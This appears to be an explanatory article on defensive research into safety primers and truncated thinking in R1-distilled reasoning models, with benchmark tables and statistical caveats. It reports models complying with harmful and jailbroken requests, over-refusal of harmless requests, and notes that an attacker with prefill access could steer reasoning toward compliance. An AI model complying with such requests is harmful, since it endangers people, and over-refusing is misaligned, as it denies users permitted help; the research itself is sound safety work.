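# Safety primers and truncated thinking: changing the start of a model's reasoning to reduce harmful answers

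## What is a safety primer, and how is it placed in a model's reasoning?

A safety primer is a short, fixed, safety-related text that the operator of a reasoning model writes at the start of the model's chain of thought. The model then continues from those words. The primer is meant to make the model answer fewer harmful requests without changing the model itself. The best-known example is "Let's think about safety first", which Jeung, Yoon and colleagues proposed in *SAFEPATH* (2025).

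In a related method, truncated thinking, the operator uses the same access to close the chain of thought at once, so that the model answers with little or no reasoning. Jiang, Xu and colleagues described two versions, ZeroThink and LessThink, in *SAFECHAIN* (2025). Safety primers and truncated thinking both depend on how language models produce text.

### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the whole sequence so far as input and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, which is all that carries over from the previous step.

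To turn this into a conversation, developers wrap the text in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special marker tokens. One marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. Any text after the assistant's marker counts as the model's output because of its position. In an ordinary chat model, the answer starts immediately after this marker, while in a reasoning model, a start tag, the chain of thought and an end tag come before the answer. The section between the tags is the thinking block, and the text inside it is the reasoning trace.

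The tags get their role from training. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 models appear in most of the experiments on primers, rewarded an early version of R1 for putting its reasoning between the two tags, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The end tag is therefore one more token in the sequence, not a switch that turns off a separate thinking module. The model normally produces it when a trace is complete, and training has made an answer likely to follow.

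The thinking block matters for safety because it adds points at which a model's response can become a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that in a chat model without a chain of thought, refusal or compliance has to be determined before the first token of the answer. In a reasoning model, it can be determined at the start of the thinking block, anywhere within it, or at the transition to the answer. Text placed at the start of the block comes before nearly all of these points.

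### Writing the first words for the model

Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's output for it. The operator sends the user's request and the markers around it as usual, but adds a few words after the start tag. The model then starts by predicting the token that comes after those words.

The model treats the primer as its own earlier output because nothing in the sequence marks who wrote it. Both kinds of text are input tokens after the assistant's marker, and the model processes them in the same way. The only clue that an operator wrote the primer is that the model may have been unlikely to generate that sentence at that point.

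Some notation makes this exact. Let $x$ be the prompt, including the template's markers up to the start tag, let $r$ be the reasoning trace and $y$ the answer. Square brackets join sequences end to end. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), which studies inserted text for safety and for several other purposes, writes ordinary generation as two loops:

$$r_i = \mathrm{LM}([x, r_{<i}]), \qquad y_j = \mathrm{LM}([x, r, y_{<j}])$$

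Each reasoning token depends on the prompt and the trace so far, and each answer token depends on the prompt, the finished trace and the answer so far. If the operator prefills a text $v$, the model's first generated token is $\mathrm{LM}([x, v])$, and every later token also has $v$ in its context. With a primer, that first token is still part of the reasoning, and the trace becomes $r = [v, r']$, where $r'$ is what the model adds. With truncated thinking, $v$ ends with the end tag, so the first generated token is already part of the answer $y$.

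In terms of probabilities, a primer gives

$$P(r', y \mid x, v) = P(r' \mid [x, v])\; P(y \mid [x, v, r'])$$

and these are the same probabilities that would apply if the model had happened to open its trace with $v$ unaided. So a primer teaches the model nothing. Out of all the traces that the model could write for a given prompt, it selects the ones that begin in a particular way, however rare that beginning would otherwise be. If those traces tend to end in refusals of harmful requests, the primer works. If the model has no such tendency to draw on, the primer has nothing to select.

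Jiang and colleagues use the request "How are you?" as their illustration. All four forms have the same prompt and markers and differ only in the text after the start tag.

| Form | What the operator writes after the start tag | What the model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | Nothing | A trace beginning "Alright, the user is asking", the end tag, the answer |
| Safety primer | "Let's think about safety first" | The rest of the trace, the end tag, the answer |
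| Empty block (ZeroThink) | The end tag | The answer |
| One-sentence block (LessThink) | "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much." and the end tag | The answer |

For a request this simple, the form makes no visible difference to the reply. In the three forms that Jiang and colleagues print (all but the primer), the model ends with "How can I assist you today?" An empty block is also less unusual for R1 models than it may look, because DeepSeek's training data left out the chain of thought for very simple queries. *DeepSeek-R1* gives "hello" as an example.

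The main difference between a primer and truncated thinking is that the primer leaves the block open, so the model can go on to reason for thousands of tokens. Jeung and colleagues give an example from a version of the model that they had trained to write the primer on its own. Given a harmless currency conversion problem, the model writes the opening sentence about safety, then writes that money conversions call for accurate and current exchange rates, and then does the arithmetic.

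Primers need not use this wording. In its safety experiments, *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* inserts "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." at the start of the trace, which does not mention safety or harm. Both texts are fixed. The operator does not know in advance which requests are harmful, so the same words go at the start of every trace, and any loss of quality they cause also affects harmless requests.

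### System prompts, filters and fine-tuning

Operators can also make a model safer with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the template places before the user's message and that is part of $x$ in the notation above. The model may or may not follow this instruction in its trace, whereas a primer is already part of the trace. The two are easy to combine, and *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tests its inserted sentence alone and with several safety prompts.

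A filter acts after the model has produced its text. The one DeepSeek runs on its own R1 service checks each user query against a list of risky keywords, sends flagged conversations and a set of safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. The filter can keep a harmful answer from the user, but it doesn't affect what R1 writes.

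Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and so changes $\mathrm{LM}$ itself. The model then keeps the new behaviour wherever anyone runs it, whereas an operator can add or drop a primer for each request. The main method in *SAFEPATH* is a form of fine-tuning, since Jeung and colleagues train the model to produce the primer, which they count as eight tokens, when a request is harmful. They call the version that only prefills the sentence "zero-shot", meaning that it involves no training. That version, ZeroThink and LessThink have become standard baselines. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), for example, compares a newer method with all three.

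Anyone who runs a model with open weights can use a primer, because they control the model's entire input, but few customers of closed models can. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* observed in 2025 that most providers did not let customers write into the reasoning. There is a security argument for this restriction, since an attacker with the same access could start the reasoning with words that favour compliance.

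### The R1 distillations

Most of the experiments use the R1 distillations. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. To make its reasoning ability available on cheaper hardware, the company fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on text from the R1 project. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 804,745 training samples. About 600,000 are reasoning problems with worked traces, overwhelmingly in mathematics and code. The rest cover writing, factual questions, role-play and other general tasks. DeepSeek trained the models on this data for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

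The large R1 model did get safety training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), this happened in the last stage of training, a round of reinforcement learning on varied prompts. For that round, DeepSeek had built a reward model from 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no such training for the distilled models.

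This gap is wider than it first appears because DeepSeek collected the reasoning samples used to train the distillations from a checkpoint, an intermediate version of the large model, that had not yet had its safety training. The general samples may still have included some refusals, because DeepSeek took part of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3, its chat model. The 70-billion-parameter distillation is a partial exception because it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that had already undergone safety tuning, while the other five started from base models.

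The resulting models are capable but often comply with harmful requests. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that three Qwen distillations complied with nearly every safe request and refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe ones. Jiang and colleagues found that the smallest distillation responded safely to 19.2% of a set of harmful requests and the largest to 55.3%, compared with 84.7% for the full R1. Even the full R1 was more prone to harmful output than V3, its counterpart without a reasoning stage, according to Marjanović and colleagues.

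Jeung and colleagues say they chose to test the distilled models because of this weakness. The choice is sensible, since a method for reducing harmful answers has to be tested on models that give them. The models are also free to download and small enough for a university laboratory to run, and their reasoning is visible. However, because they refuse so rarely without the method, they have a lot of room to improve, and a large gain in them need not mean a large gain in a model whose developer has already trained it to refuse.

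### How researchers count harmful answers

Two error rates describe a method's effect. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Either rate alone can be misleading, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% but an ORR of 100%.

Jiang and colleagues report safety the other way up. They draw $K$ responses to each prompt, usually five, and set $s_i = 1$ if response $i$ is safe and $s_i = 0$ if it is not. Then

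$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

averaged over all prompts. If every prompt is harmful, and "unsafe" means the same as "complied", Safe@1 is simply 100% minus the ASR. They also report a stricter measure, Safe@K, which gives credit for a prompt only if all $K$ responses are safe. The difference can be large. A model that gives one unsafe response in five to every prompt scores 80% on Safe@1 and zero on Safe@5. For anyone worried about a persistent user who asks again after each refusal, Safe@K is the more telling number.

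The prompts come from public benchmarks, six of which recur in this research. Two of these contain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | About 310 requests that violate usage policies, with a smaller set of 60 for quick tests |
| BeaverTails | A large collection of potentially harmful questions, with its own classifier for judging the answers |
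| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and disguised; the disguises copy tactics from real conversations |
| XSTest | 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe instructions, more detailed than those in XSTest and sorted into a fuller taxonomy of harms |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests and jailbreaks for testing whether a model refuses |

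XSTest is the benchmark designed to catch over-refusal. Results are often reported as the compliance rate on safe requests, and the over-refusal rate (ORR) is 100% minus that rate. JailbreakBench is also used simply as a source of harmful questions. *SafeKey* (2025), which studies the point at which a reasoning trace turns towards safety, takes its test queries from JailbreakBench.

When a study produces thousands of long answers, people rarely label each one. A classifier or language model, called the judge, usually does it instead. Jiang and colleagues tested four candidate judges against human labels. They collected 360 responses from six reasoning models and kept the 272 that their human labellers could call safe or unsafe. A search for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels 70.2% of the time. OpenAI's moderation service and the judge from another benchmark, HarmBench, both reached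 just over 80%. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, did best at 88.2%, and they used it for the rest of their work.

Studies also differ in what they have the judge assess. Yamaguchi and colleagues provide only the prompt and the final answer. Jiang and colleagues assess the trace and the answer together, because a trace can contain dangerous material even when the answer does not. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of responses to StrongREJECT combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Truncated thinking leaves the trace empty, so with a judge that assesses both, part of any improvement may come from the missing trace rather than from safer answers.

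Some scores are averages of graded marks rather than shares of prompts. StrongREJECT's own scoring method gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1, based on whether the model refused and, if it did not, on how specific and convincing the answer is. A vague reply to a harmful request therefore scores lower than usable instructions. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but an average of 50 (after multiplying by 100) does not mean that the model complied with half of the requests.

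A comparison between two methods is far more informative when both numbers come from the same study, because the choice of prompts, judge and scoring scale can affect the result. Jiang and colleagues ran the unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation on the full StrongREJECT set, and Llama-Guard classified 63.6% of the responses as unsafe. Jeung and colleagues ran the same unmodified model on 60 StrongREJECT prompts, with GPT-4o applying the graded scale, and reported a harmfulness score of 49.2. The two figures differ by about 14 points, although neither run used prefilled text.

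## How much does a safety primer reduce harmful answers?

In most of the R1 distillations, adding one sentence to the start of the reasoning trace reduces harmful answers by about half. The reduction is nearly three quarters on one benchmark, but only about 30% in the smallest model. Most of this evidence comes from two experiments published in 2025, each run by the researchers who proposed the sentence it tested. The two teams used different wordings, prompts and judges, which makes their rough agreement more convincing but their exact numbers hard to compare.

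### One sentence in five models

Jeung and colleagues tested five R1 distillations, four Qwen models and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without "Let's think about safety first" after the start tag. Each model answered 60 StrongREJECT prompts and the first 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. GPT-4o scored the StrongREJECT answers on that benchmark's graded scale, and BeaverDam, the classifier that comes with BeaverTails, labelled the BeaverTails answers. Lower scores are better on both benchmarks.

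| Model | StrongREJECT, no primer | StrongREJECT, primer | BeaverTails, no primer | BeaverTails, primer | Cut in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.9 | 34.6 | 58.1 | 43.1 | 29% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.2 | 14.8 | 41.4 | 22.1 | 59% |
| Llama 8B | 37.3 | 9.8 | 36.2 | 20.7 | 59% |
| Qwen 14B | 31.7 | 8.3 | 34.0 | 18.2 | 60% |
| Qwen 32B | 19.8 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 16.2 | 55% |

The last column shows the percentage fall in the mean of each model's two scores. For the 7B model, the mean drops from 45.3 to 18.45, a fall of 59%. This is a crude summary because it gives a score from 60 prompts the same weight as one from 1,000, and it mixes a graded mark with a classifier's labels.

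Excluding the 1.5B model, the primer cut the StrongREJECT score by 63% to 74% but the BeaverTails score by only 43% to 49%. Jeung and colleagues describe StrongREJECT as a test of direct refusal and BeaverTails as a source of subtler attacks. A general reminder about safety may be enough when a request is openly dangerous, but may help less when the harm depends on details that are easy to miss. The two benchmarks also use different judges, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

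With the primer, the four larger models still gave harmful answers to between 16% and 22% of the BeaverTails prompts, which is a high rate for a model offered to the public. But the 7B model with the primer scored 22.1 on this benchmark, well below the 32.0 of the 32B model without it, so adding the primer improved safety here more than a fourfold increase in size did.

On StrongREJECT, the primer cut the 7B model's score by 34.4 points (70%) and the 32B model's by 12.5 points (63%). Larger models have less room to improve, so their gains look smaller in points. The point reduction shows how many harmful answers an operator avoids, while the percentage is a better guide to whether the method works equally well in different models.

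The 1.5B model is the clear exception, perhaps because it often began with the primer's sentence about safety but then reasoned its way back to a harmful answer. Jeung and colleagues did not examine its traces for this, so the explanation is a guess. It is less likely that the model had too little tendency to refuse for the primer to bring out. In the same table, its average score fell to 6.9 with an empty thinking block, so it could avoid harmful answers when it answered at once.

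### A primer that does not mention safety

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tested a milder prefill: "Okay, the user ask for this. I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." The first sentence resembles an ordinary R1 opening, such as "Alright, the user is asking", and only the second is meant to change the model's behaviour.

The first test used the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest. GPT-4o-mini sorted each response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and only a full refusal counted as a success. Under this strict standard, a model fails if it declines and then helps anyway, as it should, but it also fails if it answers a dangerous question too vaguely to be useful.

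The 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen distillations started with refusal rates below 20%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* gives the improvement as up to 40.0 percentage points in its introduction and as over 40 points for all three models in its results. For the 32B model, a gain of 40 points means a refusal rate somewhat below 60%. The share of unsafe requests it failed to refuse therefore fell by between 40% and 50%, close to the 55% cut that Jeung and colleagues found in the same model with another sentence.

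The paper also reports results for three OpenAI models without a primer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused more than 70% of the unsafe requests, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, refused nearly all of them. Some refusals may come from filters that OpenAI runs around its models. Even so, the primer alone did not make the R1 distillations refuse as often as an ordinary commercial chat model from the same period.

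In one example, the researchers asked the 14B Qwen distillation how people made a Molotov cocktail. When they added "You are a safe assistant." after the question, the model tried to recall what the device was, worked out how to build it and explained this in its answer. When they instead put "I am a safe assistant." at the start of its reasoning, the model then wrote that it would give no information about weapons or explosives, ended its reasoning within a few sentences and refused. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two placements lead to different answers.

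The second test used SORRY-Bench, which has 450 unsafe requests, ten in each of 45 categories. GPT-4o-mini was again the judge, but with a looser standard. It counted a response as compliance only if the response could directly help with the request, so a vague, useless answer passed. The primer raised the refusal rate of the R1 distillations by about 10 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt used with it. The largest gain the paper cites for the 32B model is 26.9 points.

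### Adding a primer to a safety prompt

An operator who can write into the trace can also write a safety prompt, so it matters in practice whether the primer adds any benefit beyond that of the prompt. The same experiments included three safety prompts. The "default" prompt is the standard safety prompt for Llama 2, Meta's chat model from 2023, and forbids harmful, unethical, toxic and illegal content, among other things. The "reminder" prompt tells the model to be responsible, both before and after the user's request. The "goal priority" prompt tells it to put safety above helpfulness and to refuse if an answer could be unsafe.

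The 32B Qwen model refused roughly 40% of the unsafe XSTest requests with the reminder prompt alone and about 70% with the primer added. With the goal priority prompt and the primer, it refused about 75%, which is close to GPT-4o's rate, and still complied with about 95% of the safe requests. On SORRY-Bench, the model refused a little under 70% of unsafe requests with the default prompt alone and about 87% with the primer added. Compliance with unsafe requests therefore fell by around 60%, from about 32% to 13%.

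The primer can't have raised the SORRY-Bench score by telling the model something new, because the default prompt already begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." This is the primer's second sentence with "You are" in place of "I am". The prompt follows it with much more explicit rules, yet the model still gained nearly 20 points when the sentence appeared again inside the thinking block.

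The position of the sentence had a much larger effect than its pronoun. In a separate comparison on the 32B model, the researchers prefilled the trace with nearly the same words as the prompt, "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Refusals and compliance on XSTest stayed within 3 points of the first-person version, and refusals on SORRY-Bench fell by 0.2 to 3.8 points. In one trace, the model continued in the second person for a sentence ("You can't comply with this request") before switching to "I".

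### Models that refuse more to begin with

The appendix extends the tests to two Llama distillations, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Without a safety prompt, both gained over 40 points on XSTest, as the Qwen distillations did. The 70B model did so even though it started from a safety-tuned chat model.

Two models that started out safer gained much less. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team rather than an R1 distillation, gained about 10 points on XSTest and 5 to 15 on SORRY-Bench. Other researchers made STAR1-32B by fine-tuning the 32B Qwen distillation on about 1,000 examples that apply explicit safety guidelines. It gained 3 to 5 points on XSTest and 0.2 to 1.8 on SORRY-Bench.

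STAR1-32B is the cleaner comparison because it shares its architecture and most of its training with a model that gained around 40 points on XSTest from the primer. A small amount of safety training had already provided most of the benefit the primer could add.

### How much the wording matters

The primer "Let's think about safety first" proposes considering safety, and "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" describes a character. Neither includes a list of forbidden topics, a definition of harm or an instruction to refuse anything, so the model has to determine on its own which requests are unsafe.

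More explicit wording leads to more refusals of both harmful and safe requests. The paper that tested the honest-assistant sentence also tried a longer text on the 32B model. The longer text describes a responsible assistant that must avoid harmful or misleading output, and ends with a resolution "to verify the dangerousness of the user's request." Compared with the short version, it raised refusals of unsafe XSTest requests by about 10 points and refusals on SORRY-Bench by 3 to 10 points, but compliance with safe XSTest requests fell by more than 10 points. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, so the longer text added about 20 correct refusals and lost at least 25 good answers. The extra detail was not worthwhile on this benchmark, though the tradeoff would look better with everyday questions, which are less alarming than XSTest's.

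They also had a second language model edit the trace, with instructions to remove harmful reasoning and add a commitment to safety. On XSTest, this did better than the fixed sentence when there was no safety prompt, but worse with each of the three prompts. On SORRY-Bench, it did slightly worse throughout. The editing also takes a lot of extra computation, so the fixed sentence compares well.

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that a general call to reconsider was not enough to make a model's reasoning safe. They worked with models that reason about images as well as text, and inserted a short phrase when a monitor flagged a reasoning step as unsafe. The steps after "Wait, think again" stayed below the study's safety threshold, while those after "Wait, think safely" rose above it. The honest-assistant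 sentence suggests that the word "safe" is not essential, at least at the start of a trace, but that sentence still points the model towards careful conduct.

In the closest later test of a fixed text on an R1 distillation, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*) used a much more explicit reminder. It begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", names 14 kinds of content that the model must not provide, and adds that a disclaimer may not be sufficient. Their main method inserts the reminder only at selected moments, but they also tested a version that always puts it in the thinking block. They don't specify where in the block it goes, so it may not be a primer in the strict sense.

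Without the reminder, the 7B Qwen distillation answered 53% of 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests safely, as judged by Llama-Guard 3. The figure rose to 86% with the reminder in the user's prompt and to 100% with it in the thinking block. So a text that spells out a policy can remove nearly every harmful answer, which the short primers could not do, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests also rose from 4.4% to 31.6% with the reminder in the thinking block. Putting the reminder in the prompt achieved most of the safety gain, which suggests that position matters less when the text is explicit.

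The perfect score is less convincing because the 14 kinds of content in the reminder closely follow the 14 categories that Llama-Guard 3 uses to label unsafe text, so the model was in effect given the criteria used to judge it. A simpler check is somewhat reassuring, as the share of answers that contained a stock refusal phrase rose from 52% to 96%.

### Sampling error

StrongREJECT scores based on 60 prompts carry a lot of chance variation. If a score is the share $p$ of $n$ prompts that led to a harmful answer, its standard error (the typical distance between the measured share and the share that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give) is

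$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 7B model with the primer, $p = 0.148$ and $n = 60$, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the measured 14.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 24%.

This estimate is conservative because StrongREJECT gives graded marks. For any number $x$ between 0 and 1, $x^2 \le x$, so marks with mean $p$ have a variance of at most $p(1-p)$, which they reach only when every mark is 0 or 1.

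The more important quantity is the error of the improvement. If the two runs were independent, the squared standard errors of the scores with and without the primer would add up. Applied to the five models, this gives:

| Model | StrongREJECT: fall in points | Standard error | BeaverTails: fall in points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 34.4 | 7.9 | 19.3 | 2.0 |
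| Llama 8B | 27.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 23.4 | 7.0 | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 12.5 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 1.9 |

Both runs used the same prompts, so they were not really independent. The true errors are probably smaller, since a prompt that is hard to refuse in one run is likely to be hard to refuse in the other.

On StrongREJECT, the improvements in the 7B, 8B and 14B models are much larger than chance would explain, but those in the smallest and largest models are only about two standard errors from zero. On BeaverTails, the improvement is clear in every model, at roughly seven to nine standard errors. These errors are approximate because the 1,000 prompts were the first in the dataset rather than a random sample, but no plausible correction would make the effect disappear. With the primer, the 8B, 14B and 32B models scored 9.8, 8.3 and 7.3 on StrongREJECT, but these differences are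 too small to rank the models with only 60 prompts.

By the same arithmetic, a gain of 40 points on 200 XSTest requests is about nine standard errors. The extra 10 points from the longer text are only about two standard errors, while the loss of compliance on the 250 safe requests is about four, because rates close to 100% vary less. The evidence that the longer text lowers compliance with safe requests is therefore stronger than the evidence for its extra gain. For the safety-tuned STAR1-32B, the gains of 0.2 to 1.8 points on SORRY-Bench are too small to distinguish from zero, because even a single score on 450 requests has a standard error of 1.4 points at a refusal rate of 90%. The perfect score on 100 JailbreakBench requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

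All runs in the honest-assistant experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so repeating a run gives the same answers. A different set of 200 requests would still give different results, and the model may behave differently with random sampling.

### What the judge counts as harmful

Larger samples don't help if two judges score the same answer differently. Kim and colleagues scored each set of answers in three ways. For the same JailbreakBench answers from the unmodified 7B Qwen distillation, Llama-Guard 3 rated 53% as safe, while its successor, Llama-Guard 4, rated 73% as safe.

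The gap is even wider on the unsafe requests in XSTest. The two versions of Llama-Guard rated 75% and 82.5% of the 7B model's answers as safe, but only 33.5% contained a refusal phrase. In the honest-assistant experiments, the same model fully refused fewer than 20% of these requests, according to GPT-4o-mini. Some of the difference between 33.5% and under 20% may come from the set-up, since Kim and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model and limited the length of its trace. Most of the spread across all these figures arises because many answers neither refuse nor do harm. If a model answers a request for dangerous instructions with general remarks about the subject, Llama-Guard rates the answer as safe, but the XSTest standard counts it as a failure.

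Jeung and colleagues measured how harmful the answers were, while the honest-assistant experiments on XSTest measured whether the model refused. So a refusal rate below 60% with the primer doesn't mean that more than 40% of the answers contained usable instructions.

Prompts and decoding also affect scores, even with the same judge. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard throughout and found that the unmodified 14B distillation gave safe answers to 42.8% of the full StrongREJECT set with greedy decoding, but to 58.0% of the 60-prompt version with random sampling. The 7B model's figures were almost the same, at 36.4% and 35.3%, so no constant can convert one study's scores into another's.

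The direction of an effect is more stable than its size when a different model marks the answers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that re-marking its results with GPT-4o-mini instead of a DeepSeek model moved the scores by around 10%, but that its method, a form of training, still improved safety.

Relative reductions may also vary less between judges than percentage-point differences do. When Kim and colleagues inserted their reminder only at selected moments, the share of unsafe JailbreakBench answers fell from 47% to 10% according to Llama-Guard 3 and from 27% to 8% according to Llama-Guard 4. The drops in percentage points were 37 and 19, while the relative reductions were closer, at 79% and 70%. This is a single case, but it favours using relative figures to compare primers across studies.

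In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reduced both problems by using 2,500 harmful prompts, which keeps the standard error of a rate at or below 1 point, and having four classifiers vote on each answer. They tested newer model families and found less benefit from methods of this kind. No test of a short primer on the R1 distillations described here had as strong a design.

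## What happens when the thinking is skipped or cut short?

Closing the thinking block while it is still empty makes the R1 distillations much safer than adding a primer does. They then respond safely to nearly every plainly worded harmful request and to roughly 90% or more of the disguised ones. Forcing the same models to think for longer also makes them somewhat safer, so the length of the reasoning can't fully explain the improvement.

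### ZeroThink, LessThink and MoreThink

Jiang and colleagues proposed three ways to change how long a model thinks without retraining it. ZeroThink gives the model an empty thinking block and LessThink gives it a one-sentence block, so both send it straight to its answer. MoreThink keeps the model thinking for longer.

MoreThink acts at the end of the thinking block. When the model produces the end tag, the software deletes the tag or replaces it with a word such as "Wait", then lets the model continue. It repeats this until it has removed ten end tags or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens. After that, the software leaves the next end tag in place and the model answers. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the technique in *s1* (2025) to improve reasoning.

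Let $r^{(k)}$ be the text that the model writes before its $k$-th end tag, and $w$ the replacement word. The next stretch of reasoning is then a sample from

$$r^{(k+1)} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid [x, r^{(1)}, w, r^{(2)}, w, \ldots, r^{(k)}, w])$$

so the model always continues from everything it has reasoned so far. Given "How are you?", the model first plans a friendly reply. After one "Wait" it adds that it should mention being just a program, and after another it reminds itself to keep the tone warm.

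A model may still reason after an end tag. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes work by Zhu and colleagues on models whose thinking block an operator had filled and closed in advance. Some of the models still reasoned, either before a second end tag or in the answer itself. ZeroThink therefore removes the usual place for reasoning, which usually but not always prevents it.

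### Safety results in the R1 distillations

Jiang and colleagues tested the three procedures on all six distillations, using the full StrongREJECT set and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. They used greedy decoding to generate the responses and Llama-Guard to judge each trace and answer together. The tables give Safe@1, which here is the share of prompts that received a safe response.

| StrongREJECT | Untouched | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
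| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

| WildJailbreak | Untouched | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
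| Qwen 1.5B | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 8B | 48.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 54.8% | 97.6% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 70B | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

With ZeroThink, five of the six models reached 99.7% safe responses, or one unsafe response in 310 prompts. Even the smallest model rose from 19.2% to 95.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that answers immediately may sometimes write answers too muddled to be dangerous, which Llama-Guard would rate as safe, but that can hardly explain the same result in a 70-billion-parameter model.

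LessThink does almost as well as ZeroThink on plain requests in every model from 7B upwards, but it protects the small models poorly on disguised requests. With LessThink, the 7B model gave unsafe responses to 36% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 11% with ZeroThink. The gap is about 25 points in the three smallest models, 16 points at 14B, and 4 points at 70B.

Neither procedure gives the model room to reason, so this gap must come from the one sentence that LessThink adds. That sentence includes the claim "I can answer it", which conflicts with the aim of getting the model to refuse. A large model seems able to disregard the claim, but a small one may continue from it when a harmful request is presented as fiction or research. Jiang and colleagues used only this wording, so it might also be that any sentence in the block would weaken the effect. Testing a neutral sentence of the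 same length would settle the question.

The weakness matters more if a user can try again. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five responses to each of 50 WildJailbreak prompts. With LessThink, all five responses from the 7B model were safe for 40% of the prompts, compared with 28% with no intervention and 84% with ZeroThink. At 32B, LessThink reached 86%.

### Truncation compared with a primer

Jeung and colleagues tested ZeroThink, LessThink and "Let's think about safety first" on the same prompts with the same judges, so the three can be compared directly for the five models up to 32B. The first four columns of numbers are harmfulness scores, where lower is better, and the last three show how much each method reduced the mean score across the two benchmarks.

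| Model | StrongREJECT, LessThink | StrongREJECT, ZeroThink | BeaverTails, LessThink | BeaverTails, ZeroThink | Cut, primer | Cut, LessThink | Cut, ZeroThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 36.5 | 2.3 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 29% | 37% | 88% |
| Qwen 7B | 11.3 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 59% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 59% | 72% | 89% |
| Qwen 14B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 60% | 85% | 87% |
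| Qwen 32B | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 55% | 83% | 88% |

ZeroThink reduced measured harm by close to 90% at every model size. The 32B model gave harmful answers to 6% of the BeaverTails prompts with an empty thinking block and to 16.2% with the primer. Jeung and colleagues still prefer the primer for larger models, because these models lose much of their accuracy on hard mathematics and science when their thinking is truncated.

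The evidence that LessThink works better than the primer is weaker in small models. At 1.5B, the primer has a slightly better StrongREJECT score (34.6 against 36.5), but the difference is too small to be meaningful with 60 prompts. At 7B, LessThink leads by 3.5 points on StrongREJECT and 3.1 on BeaverTails, both less than two standard errors. From 8B upwards, LessThink has a clear advantage on BeaverTails.

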